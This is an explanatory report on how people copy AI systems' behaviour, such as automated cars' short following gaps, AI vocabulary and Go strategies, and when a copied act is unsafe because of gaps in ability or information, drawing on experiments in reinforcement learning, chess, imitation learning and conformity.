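# Should AI systems behave differently because people will copy them?

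## What the question is, and how people come to copy machines

An AI system can safely do some things that a person cannot, because it reacts faster, checks more or can undo its mistakes. People who see it do these things may copy it without having those abilities. For example, an automated vehicle on a motorway can follow the car in front closely and safely enough because it brakes almost the instant that car does. A driver in the next lane may see the short gap and close up too. At 108 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs one second to reach the brake travels 30 metres before starting to slow. In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues (2014) observed drivers in a simulator closing up in much this way.

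Should an automated car leave a longer gap than it needs because the driver in the next lane may copy it? The longer gap would take up road space, and the car's own passengers may gain nothing from it. Developers face the same choice with a coding assistant that skips a check it doesn't need, or a chatbot that answers in a confident tone.

In this report, a person copies an AI system when they do something because they saw the system do it or saw the result. Someone who lets the system do the task for them is not copying it.

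Copying does harm only when people observe an act or its result, copy the act, and lack the ability that made it safe. Many acts can't cause harm this way because nobody sees most of what software does.

Behavioural contagion is the spread of a behaviour from one actor to others who observe it, often without their noticing. Machines do not automatically cause it. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards from two accounts, one that looked human and one that was plainly a bot. No kind of award led users to post more than those who got none, and a bot's award "by lottery" led them to post less. Because the bots praised users rather than setting an example, the experiment tests machine influence in general more than copying, but it still gives reason not to assume that people will copy machines.

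The condition about ability sets this problem apart. The ability gap is a difference between what the system and the copier can do that determines whether the same act is safe for both. An act is safe to copy if it stays acceptably safe when a person with ordinary abilities performs it. Many acts are safe to copy, and some are worth copying. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts how human Go players improved by adopting ideas from AlphaGo, a program that learned largely by playing against itself, after it beat the champion Lee Sedol. A Go move is equally good whoever plays it, but a 0.3-second following distance is more dangerous when a human is driving.

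### Where the worry comes from

In 2021, behavioural scientists studying whether machines could corrupt human conduct described the worry that people might copy them. They distinguished four roles a machine might play in someone's wrongdoing: role model, adviser, partner, and delegate that carries out the wrongdoing. Their example of a role model was a trading algorithm whose manipulative strategies a trader imitates, perhaps without knowing they come from an algorithm. They thought a machine role model was less worrying than a human one, since adults had shown little sign of conforming to machines.

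The idea came back in 2026 in the debate on AI character. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, use "character" for the stable dispositions that shape how a system behaves in ethically significant situations. Most of their argument concerns what systems will do themselves, or advise powerful people to do. But they also expect AIs to influence the ethical views of the users who talk to them, both directly and through other people whose own AIs have influenced them.

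Rob Wiblin (2026) came closer to discussing copying in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an April episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He suggested that AI character could matter through advice on important decisions, through the precedent it sets for superintelligent systems, and through a "subtle cultural effect" of people spending so much time with the models. He said the way models behave is "probably going to rub off on us". MacAskill agreed and moved on, and neither offered evidence.

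Most of that debate is about traits such as honesty or flattery, which are good or bad in both people and machines. If people copied only those traits, it would be enough to build well-behaved systems. The automated car is a harder case because it drives in a way that is right for a machine with its reflexes but sets a bad example for human drivers.

Machines usually learn from human examples, but here people learn from machines. Engineers can choose a machine's examples and test what it has picked up, while nobody does that for people who pick something up from a machine. The two kinds of learning can also form a loop. ChatGPT learned English from text that people had written, yet it used words such as *delve* far more often than people did. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) then found the word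 becoming more common in unscripted speech. In science and technology podcasts, its use was about 44 percent above the expected level between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It later fell below its starting level, perhaps because people had begun to recognise it as a chatbot's word. Such speech can then become training text for later models.

### Why people copy at all

Copying others saves people the effort and danger of finding things out for themselves. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports that researchers since the 1980s have documented at least 26 rules that people seem to follow in choosing when and whom to copy. A few of these rules are directly relevant to how people copy machines.

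In success-biased copying, people copy whoever gets good results, without checking why the results are good. Brinkmann and colleagues let participants pick an earlier player to learn from, telling them only how well each had scored and that some might be machines. In the first round of learners, 90 percent picked a machine. This worked well because they could carry out the machine's strategy themselves. The same rule can mislead drivers who copy an automated car, because they can match its following distance but not the reaction time that partly accounts for its good safety record.

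People also copy when they are unsure and when finding out for themselves would be difficult or risky. New drivers and junior programmers would therefore be more likely to copy a machine than experienced ones, and the gap between their ability and the machine's is also widest. People also copy the majority, and machines can create a false impression of one, since one company's software may drive every automated car on a stretch of road. A driver who sees ten of these cars following closely might take this as the judgement of ten drivers, when a single design decision explains all ten.

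People learn from reward whom to copy, and they carry the lesson into new situations. In an experiment by Schultner and colleagues with 285 participants, one group did better by following the majority and the other by going against it. Both groups then faced new options they knew nothing about. On the first choice, 92 percent of the first group followed the majority, compared with 30 percent of the second. If the same holds on the road, the rewards of close following will mislead drivers, because it saves a little time on nearly every trip and very rarely causes harm.

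However, *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* points out that participants in laboratory studies consistently make less use of what others do than would benefit them, although theory predicts that people will copy readily whenever it helps them. So people may not copy a machine even when they have good reason to.

### Four routes from machine to person

People can copy a system by watching it act, as in the motorway case. This can be deliberate: Brinkmann and colleagues cite chess grandmasters who applied strategic concepts from an AI system after seeing it play out only a few examples. The grandmasters knew what they were studying and could judge whether it suited them, whereas a driver on the motorway may not know that software is driving the car in the next lane. Several obvious remedies, such as instructions in the manual and on-screen warnings, would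 not reach that driver, who did not buy the system.

*Using the system and keeping its habits.* A person in an automated car watches it drive for hours and then takes the wheel. *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (Louw, Goncalves and colleagues, 2020) found that drivers in a simulator followed more closely by hand after a period of automated following, apparently without being aware of it. A carryover is a change in behaviour that lasts after the person stops using the system. Users are easier to reach than bystanders, but they also get far more exposure to the system.

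People who read an AI system's advice or explanations can pick up its way of deciding or speaking. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study of clinicians whose decisions shifted after they repeatedly saw a model's predictions. The clinicians had apparently guessed the criteria behind the predictions and begun to use them without intending to.

Yakura and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect with words. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The participants then did three minutes of unrelated puzzles and described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. The synonym each person encountered was chosen at random, so the difference comes from the chatbot. Only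 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The words people copied were harmless, though, and a test a few minutes later is weak evidence of a lasting effect.

People can come to copy a machine by working with what it produced. A programmer who spends the day editing AI-written code sees its conventions, even if they never watch the AI write it. *code_transformed* (2025) reports that programs on GitHub, the code-sharing site, have moved toward the naming style of AI-written code. In C and C++, for instance, more names consist of words joined by underscores. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) found less variety in naming among newer projects across six programming languages, though the timing differed by language.

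This is the weakest of the four examples. Both findings are correlations, and the AI may have written some of the newer code. The owner of a project full of AI-written names has used the tool, but may not name things that way unaided.

### What copying is not

More generally, it is easy to mistake other effects of AI for copying, and a developer who does so will choose the wrong remedy.

**Relying on the system.** A person who relies on a system lets it decide. Researchers call trusting its recommendations too much "automation bias". *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) discusses this alongside its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people dismiss a system after seeing a few errors. Researchers can separate reliance from copying by taking the system away. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports a test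 of this kind, using a simulated diagnosis task in which the AI made systematic errors. People who followed the AI into those errors may have been relying on it, but they made the same errors again when they later worked without its advice. A more accurate system makes reliance safer, but it may do nothing about copying, since the automated car in the opening case was making no error.

Losing a skill through disuse is different from copying a machine. A driver who has relied on parking software for years parks badly, but not in the way the software parks. Disuse makes people worse in no particular direction, whereas copying moves them toward what the system did. Practice should restore a skill lost through disuse, but it may only entrench a copied habit. In their later experiments, Vicente and Matute randomly assigned participants to an AI that wrongly reported disease or one that wrongly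 reported health, so they could see whether people's own errors leaned the same way.

A system persuades someone when it changes their mind by giving reasons or applying pressure, but people can copy a system that does neither. The chatbot in the picture game never argued for "mug", and Yakura and colleagues distinguish this incidental influence from both AI-driven persuasion and deliberate imitation. A developer could therefore remove all advocacy from a system without changing its influence as an example.

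People adjust to a machine's behaviour without adopting it, and their own behaviour can move in the opposite direction. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used road recordings from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, to compare 706 occasions when a driver cut in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 when a driver cut in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers, and the difference was about as large among cars travelling at similar speeds. Gaps under five metres, however, were rarer in front of the Waymo.

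Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will give way, or they may have learned, correctly, that it brakes reliably. We can't tell which from the recordings. Yasseri and colleagues report that people are more willing to take advantage of machine partners than of human ones, and feel less guilty about it, which would fit exploitation. A passenger quoted in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) noticed the same behavior, remarking that "other cars dare to cut in front of it".

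None of these drivers was copying the Waymo. If they had been, its caution would have made them more careful. A developer choosing a following distance faces a tradeoff, because a longer gap sets a better example for the driver in the next lane but also gives that driver more room to cut in.

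## How to tell whether an act is safe to copy

An act is usually the first step of something longer, and its value depends on what the actor does next. An AI system and a person who copies it may do different things next, so to tell whether the act is safe to copy, a developer has to work out how it ends in each case.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward, has a notation for this. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each situation. Q(s, a) is the total reward an actor can expect after choosing act a in situation s and following its policy from then on. The same act therefore has one value under the system's policy, Qsys, and another under the copier's, Qcop. Copying costs the copier something when both of these hold:

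- Qsys(s, a) ≥ Qsys(s, b) for every alternative b
- Qcop(s, a) < Qcop(s, b) for at least one alternative b

The act is the best choice for the system, but the copier would do better with a different one. The ability gap is whatever difference between the system and the copier reverses the ranking of these choices. Here "act" means what the actor tries to do, so a mistake in carrying it out counts as one of the consequences.

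On the motorway, an automated car does better to close up to 0.3 seconds behind the next car, but a driver with ordinary reflexes does better to hang back.

An act that meets both conditions is unsafe to copy only when the expected harm is more than people would accept. If the copier loses only a few seconds, the act is still safe to copy.

### A walk along a cliff

Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning has an example, in its section on *Q-learning*, in which the order reverses. A walker crosses a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the squares between those corners are a cliff. The walker loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff.

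Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods on this grid, both of which move at random on a tenth of steps. Q-learning values each act as if the best possible steps will follow, so it learns the path along the cliff edge, and its walker occasionally falls off. Sarsa values each act by what the walker does next, including random moves, so it learns a longer path further from the cliff. Q-learning finds the right values for a walker that always takes the best step, but its walker scores worse than Sarsa's because some of its moves are random.

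The numbers are easier to work out on a smaller grid, five squares wide and three high, with three squares of cliff between start and goal. The edge path takes six steps: one up, four across and one down. The safer path goes one row higher and takes eight. Now suppose that in a tenth of steps the walker moves in one of the four directions at random, and steps back onto the path after being knocked off it. Solving the equations for the expected score from each square gives these totals:

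| Walker | Edge path | Safer path |
|---|---|---|
| Never slips | −6 | −8 |
| Slips in a tenth of steps | −18.5 | −12.1 |

The edge path scores two points higher than the safer path for a walker who never slips, but more than six points lower for one who sometimes does. The second walker has a 2.5 percent chance of slipping down on any step, and on three squares of the edge path, one such slip means a fall. Along the safer path, a fall takes two slips down without a recovery in between. The exception is the start square, which has the cliff on its right and is shared by both paths.

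Even slight clumsiness in a copier can reverse which path is better. On this grid, the two paths are equally good when the walker slips on about one step in forty. A copier who wrongly chooses the edge won't quickly learn from experience, since about nine in ten walks along it end without a fall.

### Chess engines with weak partners

We know exactly how often the walker on the grid slips. In most real tasks nobody can write down the copier's policy, but in chess we can approximate it, because websites have recorded enormous numbers of games by players at every level.

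A chess move is safe to copy only if the player can follow it up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) points out that players often take a move from a chess engine and then find that they can't. The researchers therefore set out to build strong engines that a much weaker player could take over from at any point. The ideas Go players took from AlphaGo likewise helped only those who could carry on from them.

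The researchers used two existing chess programs. Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, plays at a superhuman level. Maia 1100 imitates people rated 1100, who are better than only about a fifth of players on the site Lichess. In the tag-team version of the game, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak member plays it, and the two can't consult. In the other version, "hand and brain", the strong member chooses a type of piece and the weak member chooses a move with it.

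The researchers then built three new partners for Maia. The first searched ahead using Maia's predictions of how a game would continue. The second considered every combination of who might play the next two moves and chose the move with the best average chance of winning. The third was a copy of Leela trained further on games between mixed teams. Each partner teamed up with Maia against Leela and another Maia.

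All three beat Leela's team, scoring between 55 and 66.5 percent of the points in the tag-team games and between 55 and 60 percent in hand and brain. In ordinary chess against Leela, none scored more than 14 percent, and the engine that searched with Maia's predictions scored less than 1 percent.

The new engines did well because they left their partner in positions it could handle. The two-move engine gave up an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance per move, compared with 1.16 for Leela, but its partner gave up only 3.37, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. Being weaker was not enough to make the new engines better partners, since a team with a second Maia in the strong engine's place won only 7.5 percent of the points in the tag-team games.

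Some of this advantage came from setting traps for the other team's Maia, which has nothing to do with copying. Hamade and colleagues therefore also tested a version of the two-move engine that only helped its own partner. It still took 57 percent of the points, compared with 62.5 percent for a version that only set traps. The 57 percent is more relevant here because it measures how much a strong player can gain by leaving a weaker partner in positions it can manage.

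The engines also had to suit their partner's style. The two-move engine built for Maia scored only 44 percent when paired with a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, which was about as strong as Maia but played very differently. It did better with models of 23 individual human players, beating Leela's team with 18 of them, even though it relied on a general model of players at that level.

To estimate Qcop, a developer needs records of what people do, including their mistakes, because a weakened version of the system can't be assumed to act like a less skilled person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested weakened versions of the chess engine Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it could look. These versions did not play like weak people, and the strongest versions were better at predicting human moves, even those of fairly weak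 players.

The tag-team experiments involved no people, so they show what a weak partner needs rather than how human copiers behave. But a developer can use the same method for other tasks by letting the system act in a simulator, stopping it, and handing the rest of the task to a person. If the person often gets into trouble from there, the act was probably not safe to copy.

### Copying part of a routine

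People usually copy one thing an AI system does and keep their other habits, so the act they copy has to work alongside those habits.

In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri tested which single piece of a machine's strategy helps people most. Online participants ran a virtual kitchen, dividing chopping, cooking and plating among a chef, a sous-chef and a server with different skills. They tried to finish four burgers in as few steps as possible. In the harder version, the chef left after two rounds, and participants played four more with only the sous-chef and server.

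The researchers randomly gave 1,011 participants in this version one of three tips or no tip:

- "Sous-chef should plate twice" came from a method that simply tried to match people's acts to those of the best strategy.
- "Server should cook twice" came from an algorithm that looked for the change with the greatest effect on the final result.
- "Server should cook once" was the tip that earlier players chose most often.

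Participants who got the second tip finished the last round in an average of 37.1 steps; the best possible result was 34. Nineteen percent of them played perfectly, compared with less than 1 percent in every other group. Participants who got the plating tip did worse than those who got no tip.

Plating twice was part of the best strategy, but adopting it alone didn't help because it came at the end of the game, after slow cooking had already delayed everything. Having the server cook twice freed the sous-chef for later work. This tip looked wrong because the server cooked slowly, and many participants ignored it at first. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds.

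Bastani and colleagues wanted to find the tip that would most improve a person's policy if the person changed only that one rule, which is the same idea as comparing acts by Qcop. They couldn't calculate this directly, so they took situations that real players had reached and scored each act as if perfect play would follow. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an act's consequences matter more than how often the machine performs it, but the scoring did not account for whether people could play well enough after the act to benefit from it. The participants also read advice rather than watching a machine work.

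*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) analyses what happens when the follow-up fails. In its example, retold here as a medical case, a doctor's usual treatment brings patients to a good state that earns 1 point per period. An algorithm recommends a new treatment that earns an extra 0.1 points along the way and leads to the same good state if the doctor follows it up correctly. But the doctor has no experience with the new treatment, and their usual habits at the follow-up stage lead to a bad state that loses 1 point per period.

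If each period counts half as much as the one before, the doctor's usual practice is worth 0.50 and the algorithm's full strategy is worth 0.55. A doctor who has a 50 percent chance of following the algorithm at each step gets about 0.28. Raising that chance to 90 percent gives 0.455, which is still worse than ignoring the algorithm. The new strategy is better than the usual practice only if the doctor follows it more than 95 percent of the time.

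A doctor who adopts half of a slightly better strategy can lose several times what the whole strategy would have gained. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any level of adherence short of complete, there are problems with arbitrarily large losses. Their doctor at least receives a recommendation for the second step, while someone who copies what they happened to see may know only the first step.

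### What the copier cannot see

Even a skilled and careful person can go wrong by copying an AI system that had information they lacked. The same problem arises when researchers train one program, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, that has more information. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls the resulting difference in behaviour the "imitation gap". In one of its examples, the teacher is given the location of the best prize and immediately opens the door hiding it. The student isn't given the location, so the teacher appears to open different doors on different occasions for no reason, and training on those choices can leave the student picking at random.

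*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) gives a condition under which a student can match its teacher exactly. The condition is that, for someone who knows everything the student can see, also knowing what the teacher can see would not help predict the teacher's act. A developer can apply this by checking whether the system's choice ever depends on something the copier can't see.

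In one test, the teacher sees every square around it, so it can safely move sideways without turning. The student sees only the three squares in front. The teacher always reached the goal, but a student trained simply to imitate it did so in only 12 percent of attempts. Across three navigation tasks, such students succeeded in 12 to 28 percent of attempts. When the researchers gave students the teacher's information, the imitation methods matched or came close to the teacher, which suggests that the missing information caused the failures.

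Later methods change the teacher instead of trying to correct the student. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) penalised a teacher for acts its student could not match. In one example, the student has to get past a maze but can't tell lava from the safe path. An ordinary teacher takes the short route through the maze, while the penalised teacher goes around it, and its student can follow.

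Mammadov and colleagues went further and let the teacher use only information that the student also had. Students then succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of attempts in the three navigation tasks, and the teachers' own success rates fell by at most one percentage point. Those rates don't reflect the extra steps a teacher may need to set a good example. In one task, the original teacher knew which corner held the goal, while a teacher without that knowledge had to search for it.

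A copier sometimes needs to make a check that the demonstrator doesn't. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes a robot that has no sense of touch and learns from people how to pick fruit. The robot would need to gather more information by eye, but people never demonstrate this because they can feel the fruit. A person copying a machine can have the same problem, since much of a machine's checking leaves no visible trace.

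The students in these experiments were all programs that imitated whatever they were shown. A person who can't see enough may notice this and hold back, so the experiments are better evidence about which acts are hard to copy than about how often people will copy them badly.

### Abilities to compare

Developers can rarely calculate Qsys and Qcop for a real task, but they can go through the abilities most likely to make the two differ.

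| Ability | What to compare | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction speed | How soon each responds to a sudden change | An automated car can follow closely, but a driver at the same distance brakes too late. |
| Perception | What each can see, hear or measure | A car's sensors detect a cyclist in the dark, so it keeps its speed. A driver would not see the cyclist in time. |
| Attention | How long each can keep watch without a lapse | Software can watch a narrow safety margin all day, while a person's mind wanders. |
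| Memory | How much each can recall while acting | A coding assistant searches a whole project before changing one line. A programmer may forget what else depends on it. |
| Hidden checking | What each verifies out of sight | A chatbot tests an answer several times and then states it in one confident sentence. A person copies only the confidence. |
| Ability to undo | Whether each can reverse a mistake, and how fast | An assistant deletes files in a spare copy of a project, and a programmer deletes the originals. |
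| Who bears the loss | Who pays for a failure, and how much they can absorb | A firm spreads an algorithm's losses over thousands of trades. A private trader may have staked their savings on one. |

The last row is more about circumstances than skill, but it belongs on the list because two actors with the same chance of failing can face very different losses. On the road, some of the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision.

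A large difference in one of these abilities doesn't always make an act unsafe to copy. A chatbot remembers far more recipes than any cook, yet most of its recipes are safe to follow, because following them takes little memory. The developer should ask which ability keeps the act from ending badly, and whether ordinary copiers have it. If copiers vary widely in that ability, an act that is safe for the average copier may still be dangerous for others. For example, a new driver can get into trouble with a gap in traffic that an experienced driver could manage.

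Sometimes the copier is more able than the one it copies. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that a robot may record what happens more accurately and at a higher rate than the human expert it learns from. People can also know things that a machine doesn't. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended box sizes without considering that some items fold or compress, and workers fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. A worker who copied the algorithm would have wasted some cardboard but put nobody in danger.

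In another version of the doctor's case, the doctor's habits at the second stage are better than the algorithm's advice. A doctor who follows the algorithm half the time then scores about 0.78, more than either strategy alone. Here the copier does best to copy the algorithm's first step and use their own judgement for the second.

Copying a less able machine can still be dangerous if its caution creates a risk. An automated car may brake hard for a plastic bag because it can't tell what the bag is. A driver who can see that it's only a bag has no reason to brake, but one who has learned to brake for anything in the road may do so anyway and be hit from behind.

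## How to tell whether people are really copying

Suppose drivers on a motorway full of automated cars follow each other more closely than drivers elsewhere. They may be copying the cars, but the pattern could have at least four other causes. If one of those is the real cause, making the cars keep a longer gap might not change how people drive.

### Four other explanations

Self-driving cars and human drivers may be responding to a common cause. On a crowded motorway, everyone follows closely. Trends over time raise the same problem. A chatbot may favour a word that was already coming into fashion, in which case people would have used it more often even without the chatbot.

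People also choose company that resembles them. Programmers who already write terse code may be the first to adopt an assistant that writes tersely. If a researcher compared them with programmers who don't use it, their terser code would look like the assistant's influence, even though they wrote that way before they installed it.

Sometimes a person's work resembles an AI's because the AI did it. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional Go player secretly used an AI program during an online match, and she confessed two months later. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) compared her first 50 moves with the best moves an AI program could find. Her average move lowered her chance of winning by 1.02 percentage points in that match, compared with 2.35 in her other matches. Someone who saw only the moves might have concluded that she had learned to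 play like a machine.

Most cases are less clear than hers. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words typical of chatbots had become more common in the abstracts of machine learning papers and in conference talks. But a speaker may be reading from notes that a chatbot polished. Similarly, chatbots may have written or edited some of the code behind the changes in style on GitHub.

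Finally, people may react to a machine without copying it. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an experiment in which people could turn down an unfair share of money at a cost to themselves. Those who thought their choices would help train an AI turned down more unfair offers because they wanted to teach it fairness. The AI had set no example for them to follow. The drop in posting after a bot's lottery award on Reddit may also have been a reaction. Or it may have been chance, since Oda and colleagues compared nine groups without correcting for the number of comparisons.

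### What each design rules out

| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at random who sees the machine | A common cause, and people choosing similar company | The machine may be doing the work, or people may be reacting to it |
| Vary the dose, meaning how much of the machine people see | An unrelated change that affects everyone equally | If people choose their own dose, those who choose more may have been different from the start |
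| Test people after the machine has gone | The machine doing the work | A reaction may outlast the machine |
| Show different groups different behaviour | A general reaction to machines, if each group moves toward what it saw | People may go back to their old ways later |

A good study combines several of these methods. Testing people after the AI is removed is not enough by itself, because the people who rejected unfair offers kept doing so when no AI was involved. Yakura and colleagues' picture game with "mug" and "cup" was better designed because it combined random assignment, different words for different people, and a test without the chatbot. Similarly, Vicente and Matute gave people medical AIs that erred in opposite directions.

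### A strategy that outlasted the machines

Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether people would keep using a machine's strategy once the machine was gone. Their 1,155 participants played a game on a network of 12 points joined by links. Each player made ten moves, and each move along a link either lost 50 points or gained up to 400. Players had to take three losses to reach the links worth 400. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points, while one who accepted the losses could earn up to 2,650.

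The researchers randomly divided the participants among 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, every player was human. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, which were programs that learned from reward and could practise on 1,000 networks in the five minutes that people spent on six. No machines played in the later generations.

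Each player in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. For each of four networks, they watched that player's solution, repeated it, and then tried the network alone. They then solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from those solutions. Apart from this practice, nobody saw the same network twice, so memorising a route didn't help.

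Given the choice, 90 percent of the second generation picked a machine. In 9 of the 15 populations that had started with machines, people were still using the machine's strategy in the last generation. In the other six, at least one person learned the strategy from a machine, but it later died out. Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, only one discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person.

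The benefit also lasted. Over the four later generations, people in the populations that had started with machines earned about 309 points more per network than people in the all-human populations. In the final generation, they still earned about 229 more. When asked to describe their approach, between 30 and 50 percent of players in each generation wrote about accepting losses on purpose, which indicates that many of them understood what they were doing.

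This experiment addresses all four of the other explanations. Brinkmann and colleagues assigned people to populations at random, which rules out a common cause or a preference for similar company. The machines had left, so they couldn't be doing the work themselves. The researchers also compared each human move with the one the machine would have made in the same position. People in the populations that had started with machines matched the machine's move more often, which a general reaction to machines would not explain.

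The experiment shows that people copied the machine, but not that copying does harm. Participants could carry out the strategy as well as the machine could, because anyone who takes a link loses 50 points and accepting that loss doesn't require fast reflexes. To test for harm, researchers would need a strategy that works for the machine but fails for people, and would need to see whether people choose it anyway.

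Two other details limit what a developer can conclude. Participants chose high-scoring teachers without knowing which were machines, and they might have chosen differently if the researchers had labelled the machines. Choosing a successful teacher also didn't guarantee learning from it. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine, even in the six populations that had lost the strategy.

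### Go players and podcasters

Professional Go players seem to have learned from machines in a similar way, and it made them better. Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They used KataGo, a program that plays better than any person, to compare each move with the best one available. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game.

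Go players had probably absorbed some of the ideas behind the programs' moves, because memorisation alone can't explain how their play improved. About 60 percent of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game has followed a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game. Players also responded better when an opponent made a move that the program would not have chosen.

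Professionals weren't randomly assigned to study with AI, so something else that changed in Go around 2016 could have caused the improvement. The earlier study, which also covered the cheating case, gives some evidence that AI was the cause. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves, while programs released from October 2017 also showed each side's chance of winning and how the program would answer other moves. In 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, Shin, Kim and Kim found almost no improvement when only AlphaGo's games were available and a marked improvement after the later programs were released, mostly in the first 50 moves of a game. Professionals who were doing military service and couldn't use the programs did not improve, although they may also have had less time to practise.

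Seeing a strong move seems to have helped players very little until they could also see how to follow it up, much as with chess players who borrow an engine's move.

The hardest problem in studying vocabulary is telling a person's own words from a chatbot's. Yakura and colleagues therefore studied speech, using about 737,000 hours of podcasts. They kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns talking, and trained a program to pick out unscripted speech, using examples that people had identified by their hesitations, repetitions and corrections.

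The researchers also had to show that words like *delve* weren't already becoming popular. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining other words that had followed the same trend before its release and that ChatGPT didn't favour. The 44 percent rise in *delve* is relative to this estimate. They then repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no similar rise in the words it favours.

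If people were picking up words from ChatGPT, the words it favoured most should have spread most. To identify these words, the researchers had GPT models edit human writing and counted which words they added. Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, and the effect weakened further down the list. Use of *delve* rose about 30 percent in education and business podcasts and 9 percent in a general sample, but fell slightly in sports podcasts.

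This pattern fits the idea that people copy AI more when they read more of its writing, since people in science and technology probably read more of it. But nobody measured how much each speaker had read, and a podcaster may have picked up *delve* from a colleague instead of a chatbot. The picture game avoids the second problem because the influence did come from a chatbot.

### Following an absurd choice

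The Go players had good reason to learn from a program that beat them. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, Klichowski (2020) tested whether people would follow a machine whose choice made no sense.

He asked 1,500 people online to imagine a police officer with one minute to find a terrorist among six people. The officer knew only how many Facebook friends each person had and how often they posted. Four of the six stood out in some way, while persons C and F were average in both respects. Half of the participants, chosen at random, decided without help, and almost none of them picked C or F. The other half learned that an AI had picked C, and 35 percent of them also picked C, making it the most common choice.

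In a second experiment, 55 people watched a humanoid robot appear to think for about ten seconds and pick C. More than 85 percent agreed with it. This result is weaker because the experiment had no comparison group, and asking people in a questionnaire whether they agreed with the robot may have encouraged them to say yes.

People in the first experiment explained that they trusted AI not to make mistakes. Those who had watched the robot thought it must know something they didn't. This is a worrying reason to copy, because even if a strange act is based on hidden knowledge, the person copying it doesn't have that knowledge.

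However, participants had just seen the machine's choice when they answered, so they may have been relying on it for a single decision. Klichowski didn't test whether they would later judge other suspects in the same way. He also had no group that saw a person pick C, so we don't know whether a human example would have influenced participants as much. Since the task had no right answer, they had little reason to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

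### Adults, children and robots

Adults are harder to sway when they can see the right answer for themselves. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People repeated the group's answer about a third of the time.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the test with robots. They randomly assigned 60 adults to judge the lines alone, with three actors or with three small humanoid robots. The adults made more mistakes when the actors gave wrong answers. When the robots gave wrong answers, the adults made no more mistakes than people working alone. An earlier experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues, with four robots, also found that adults followed people but not robots.

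Children aged seven to nine did follow the robots. Vollmer and colleagues tested 43 children, and when the robots were wrong, the children sitting with them made more mistakes than the children working alone. About three-quarters of these mistakes matched the robots' answer. The children did no worse when the robots were right, so the robots weren't just distracting them. But no children sat with human actors, so we can't tell from this experiment whether robots influence children as much as people do.

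Later results for adults are mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) notes that Salomons and colleagues found that adults conformed to a group of robots in a different version of the task, and suggests that the outcome depends on the set-up and on how people and robots interact. In *Adults still can't resist* (2022), Zhao, Li and colleagues objected that in daily life people are more likely to outnumber a robot than the other way round. They studied that situation and concluded that a robot can make adults conform.

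*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that people generally feel less pressure to fit in with machines than with other people, but the pressure grows when a robot looks or acts more human. It also cites a study suggesting that people don't see agreement among several AIs as a sign that the answer is more reliable. If so, ten automated cars following closely may influence a driver less than ten human drivers doing the same, provided the driver knows the cars are automated.

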